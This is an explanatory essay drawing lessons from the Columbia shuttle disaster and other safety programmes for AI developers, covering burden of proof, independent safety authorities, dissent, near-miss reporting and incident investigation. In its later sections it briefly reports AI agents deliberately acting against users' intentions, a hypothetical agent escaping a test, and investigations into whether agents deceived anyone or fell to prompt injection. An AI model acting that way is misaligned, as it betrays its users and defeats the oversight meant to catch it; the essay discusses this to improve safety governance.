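About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, so every strike was a departure from the specification. After the first strike, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem that fell after the next flight, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

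| Weakness before Challenger | What NASA did | What the board found in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff had little authority | Created a headquarters safety office under a senior official | The office set policy and gave advice but did not run the shuttle's safety work |
| Safety staff depended on the projects for money | Left the funding as it was, even after government auditors criticised it in 1990 | The shuttle programme still paid for most of its own oversight |
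| Serious anomalies looked like routine ones | Introduced the label "out-of-family" for events outside past experience | Foam strikes counted as "in-family" and got less attention |
| Launch reviews lost information on the way up | Revised the reviews | They still lost information, and because everyone signed, nobody was accountable |

Later decisions undid some of the reforms. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, and a good deal of the responsibility for safety, to a single contractor, and the programme cut its mandatory inspections by more than half. An outside panel concluded that year that the streamlining had created no unacceptable risks. In 1999 another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA had good advice before the accident, but no outsider could make it follow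 that advice.

The reforms may even have made people less careful. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's many changes encouraged it to believe the system was safe. The 87 missions without a major incident also encouraged this belief, although by the rule of three, that record was consistent with a disaster rate as high as about one flight in 30.

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Diane Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents in the Columbia board's report, so the board's conclusion that NASA had normalised deviance again is not an independent test of her theory. The evidence about money and authority is firmer, because auditors had recorded it 13 years before the Columbia accident.

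NASA changed its organisation chart more than who controlled the money and the decisions. Reforms can erode like other safeguards, so someone needs to check years later whether they still work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the vigilance that follows an accident to "inevitably dissipate", so it asked for structural changes.

### Proceeding only on positive evidence

If a release may proceed only on positive evidence of safety, missing evidence is a reason to wait. Columbia's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof while the shuttle was in orbit, as Thiokol's engineers had the night before Challenger's launch. The Columbia engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how. Only the pictures could have shown whether the need existed. The engineers' computer model could not settle the question because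 the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

The two cases show how reversing the burden of proof can hide a danger. They do not show how much the reversal raises the risk, because nobody has counted how often NASA did it without harm.

After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE and limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent inspectors had recertified it. This was a practical way to require proof of safety, because the submarines could still sail in the meantime. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that each more capable generation of AI models should need its own evidence of safety, however well the previous one did.

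Nobody can prove that a complex system is completely safe, so people under pressure will argue about how much evidence is enough. They should decide this before they see the results. If the shop commits in September to requiring 3,000 clean checks before it raises its approval limit, the manager will find it harder to accept 300 in December.

The rule also needs a safe state to fall back on. NASA could postpone a launch, but it could not leave Columbia in orbit indefinitely. Stopping an AI system that people rely on may cause harm too, which is another reason to plan graded steps like the shop's.

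### A safety function that can stop a release

Managers who are responsible for cost and schedule have a reason to waive a safety requirement whenever it holds them up. The Columbia board therefore recommended a technical authority that would own the requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the schedule.

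One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, so he had to assess his own work independently. Waivers had also accumulated. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. About three-quarters of them had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

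Three organisations that separate safety from the schedule had good records: the Navy's submarine safety programme, its nuclear reactor programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for those rockets, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the figures come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups may have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads.

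Independence can leave safety staff knowing too little. According to the board, NASA's safety staff had to either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information. The Navy's reactor programme reduces this problem by making the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office of inspectors.

AI developers face the same choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* repeats a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI closed its preparedness team in July 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams. A later editor's note says that the transfer of the work to these staff is not in dispute. The change could bring the assessors closer to the engineering or put them under people with launch dates to meet, depending on whom they report to.

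Barkett and colleagues argue that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule a decision to delay. Somebody still has to be able to correct a safety team that is wrong, so a developer could give its board of directors that power and require written reasons each time the board uses it. In an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of AI agents did better with a named safety lead. This supports giving a particular person responsibility for safety, though people may not behave like AI agents.

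### Written answers to dissent

Objections can be shortened or lost as they move up an organisation. The engineers' first briefing on the damage to Columbia took 40 minutes, but the version that reached the managers in charge of the mission took three. Emails from worried engineers at two NASA centres never reached those managers.

Barkett and colleagues propose that organisations record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up by a route that bypasses the managers under pressure to ship. Whoever answers must then state why the danger is acceptable, and others can check the record. The Navy's reactor programme goes further by requiring its managers to critically examine a proposal themselves if nobody disagrees with it.

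Putting an objection in writing does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing six months before Challenger's last flight. The duty to reply is new, but there is little evidence that it would have changed a decision like the one to launch Challenger. Managers could also answer every objection with the same stock reply. An auditor should therefore look for objections that changed the plan, and ask what happened to the people whose objections did not.

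People who raise objections may still face hostility, even at NASA, which has had more than 20 years to learn from the Columbia disaster. In February 2026 the agency published its investigation of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, witnesses described yelling in meetings, colleagues berating safety engineers on muted microphones, and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views.

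### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

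The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

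Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without seeing the policies, the material the researchers shared, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff. A company needs to protect secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, but it can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens people who have done nothing wrong. The researchers say they fear that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

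This dispute concerns contact with outsiders, so a procedure for internal dissent would not have settled it. Before an outside investigation starts, a developer could state in writing what its staff may tell the investigators and who decides doubtful cases. Someone who does not report to the managers involved could also review any dismissal connected with such contact. Both steps would also protect the developer, since it could show that it had followed a rule set in advance.

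The law only partly protects staff who raise safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. It does not cover conversations with outside evaluators.

### Reporting near misses

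American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator, the FAA, and removes names before passing on what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The system therefore collects reports of near misses that people would otherwise have good reason to hide.

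The same agency, NASA, had much less success with an anonymous reporting system for its own employees. The Columbia board found that staff still had difficulty getting dissenting views up through the hierarchy. People seldom used the shuttle programme's hazard reports, and a task force had warned in 2002 that some procedures might compromise anonymity. A reporting channel does little if staff do not trust it or nobody acts on their reports.

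Reports are harder to keep confidential in a small group. If only four people were on call when an AI agent escaped from a test, a report of the escape nearly identifies its author. A reporting system shared by many developers would help, because its operator could combine similar cases before publishing them.

Voluntary reports also cannot show how often mistakes happen. If the clothing shop receives two reports of wrongly approved refunds in March and eight in April, its clerks may have become more careless or more willing to report mistakes. Checking a sample of refunds would show which. The shop should use the reports to learn how mistakes happen, and should not set staff a target of fewer reports, since they could meet it by keeping quiet.

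Organisations also have to decide which near misses deserve a full investigation, and a fixed threshold helps only if the people running the programme cannot delay applying it. NASA eventually classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, along with Challenger and Columbia (Michigan Public, 2026). Astronomy explains that damage of more than $2 million is enough for this classification, even if nobody dies. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* lists the failure to apply it from the start among NASA's mistakes.

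### Independent investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, identifies a probable cause and sends recommendations to the FAA. It is independent of both the FAA and the industry, and it publishes its findings in full. The historian Galison notes that lawmakers deliberately kept its conclusions out of court, which should make witnesses more willing to be frank. The board can only recommend, so its influence depends on its reputation and on a regulator willing to act.

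METR proposed something comparable for AI in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which companies would log incidents systematically and outside researchers would lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

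METR wants investigators to establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active and whether the agent tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether it had rewarded similar behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

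An agent can also go wrong because of a prompt injection or because it misunderstood its task. Telling these causes apart requires records that rarely become public, such as the agent's written reasoning, its browsing history and the details of its tools. Developers and their customers need to start keeping those records before anything goes wrong. If a shop deletes its agent's logs after a week, nobody can reconstruct a fraud that began months earlier.

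Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, but METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI also set the scope of the researchers' inquiry. Barkett and colleagues instead want outside evaluators to have access that does not depend on a developer's cooperation and funding that does not come from the organisations they evaluate.

An investigation that takes months may be too slow for an industry that replaces its models so often. An aircraft investigation can protect passengers on the same type of aircraft for decades, while a finding about one AI model may arrive after its developer has retired it. METR suggests publishing narrower findings first, which would give others the basic facts sooner. Findings about training methods or decision-making should also stay useful for longer than findings about one model.

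### Change logs and the law

Investigators and auditors need to know which rules applied on a given day. Companies can make this hard to establish by changing a document while keeping the same address or version label. Zhu found nine safety-framework files that developers had replaced in this way, and two of the replacements materially changed the commitments.

Both the EU and California now regulate how developers revise these documents and report incidents. The table's rules on updates come mainly from Zhu (2026), and its incident deadlines come from the texts adopted in 2025.

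| | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have signed the safety chapter | Large frontier developers; the incident duty covers smaller ones too |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After an update | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed; a copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days | After a material change, the new text and a justification, published within 30 days |
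| After a serious incident | First report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer can lawfully leave many near misses unreported.

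Neither set of rules requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed, so a company can explain at length why it revised its framework without saying what it revised. In Zhu's data, developers' accounts did not identify 60% of material changes before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards. The data cover only three revisions before that date and five after it, so they are weak evidence about the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

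Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, does part of this automatically. The redline Anthropic published for a small revision of its framework showed all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two. But a redline does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones, and Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision.

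Even a complete list would not stop a company from weakening its rules. NASA, for example, thoroughly documented its acceptance of O-ring damage. A list mainly helps outsiders notice a series of small steps in one direction, if somebody reads several years of entries together.

### The habits of reliable organisations

Some researchers think culture matters more than any single procedure. According to high-reliability theory, a well-designed and well-managed organisation can compensate for human error and so avoid the accidents its technology would otherwise cause. Its supporters point to habits such as worrying about small failures, resisting simple explanations and letting people with the relevant knowledge make decisions in an emergency.

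The Columbia board found many of these habits in the Navy's reactor programme. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to relax a limit can find out why it was set. The programme had taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 people since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training for its own engineers.

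The programme had also completed more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, the accident rate is probably below one in 1,800 reactor-years. That is a strong record, but it does not show which habit was responsible, or how much was due to reactor design and steady funding. Researchers who study only successful organisations cannot tell whether failed ones had the same habits.

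Critics doubt that good habits are enough, and Perrow's theory of normal accidents supports them. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* documents a series of close calls in the US nuclear weapons system despite its safe record, which suggests that an organisation can look highly reliable partly because it has been lucky.

The Columbia board drew on both sides. It wanted NASA's staff to believe they could prevent accidents, because people who think disasters are inevitable may accept risks they could remove. It also accepted Perrow's warning about extra layers of protection. An AI developer could sensibly adopt the Navy's habits on the same basis, without counting them in a safety case as evidence that failures will be rarer.

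### Delay and ritual

All these safeguards take time, and the delay can cost more than it saves. Suppose a two-week review holds up an improvement to the refund agent that would save the shop £200 a day. The review costs £2,800 in lost savings. If it has a 10% chance of preventing another £40,000 loss, it is worth £4,000 and the shop should wait. If the chance is only 5%, the review is worth £2,000, which is less than it costs. Delay can also leave a system less safe, for example when the delayed update fixes a security flaw.

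An organisation can keep most of the benefit by reviewing some changes more strictly than others. A change that loosens a safeguard, gives an agent new powers or would be hard to reverse should wait for approval. Staff should be able to tighten a limit or switch the agent off immediately and explain why afterwards.

The more serious objection is that safety procedures can become ritual. NASA had plenty of procedure, yet the Columbia board criticised managers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the basics of safety. It also criticised a review system that produced a lot of data but little real communication. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that people can normalise a danger while following every rule. Adding rules is therefore unlikely to be enough.

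The best reply is to test the review. If a review has approved 50 releases in a row, the releases may all have been safe, or the review may approve everything. The shop's owner could find out by submitting ten flawed changes over a year, without telling the reviewers which they are, and withdrawing any they approve. Reviewers who catch only half of such flaws have about a one in 1,000 chance of catching all ten. If the reviewers miss several, the owner should give them more time or authority, or abolish the review so that nobody relies on it.
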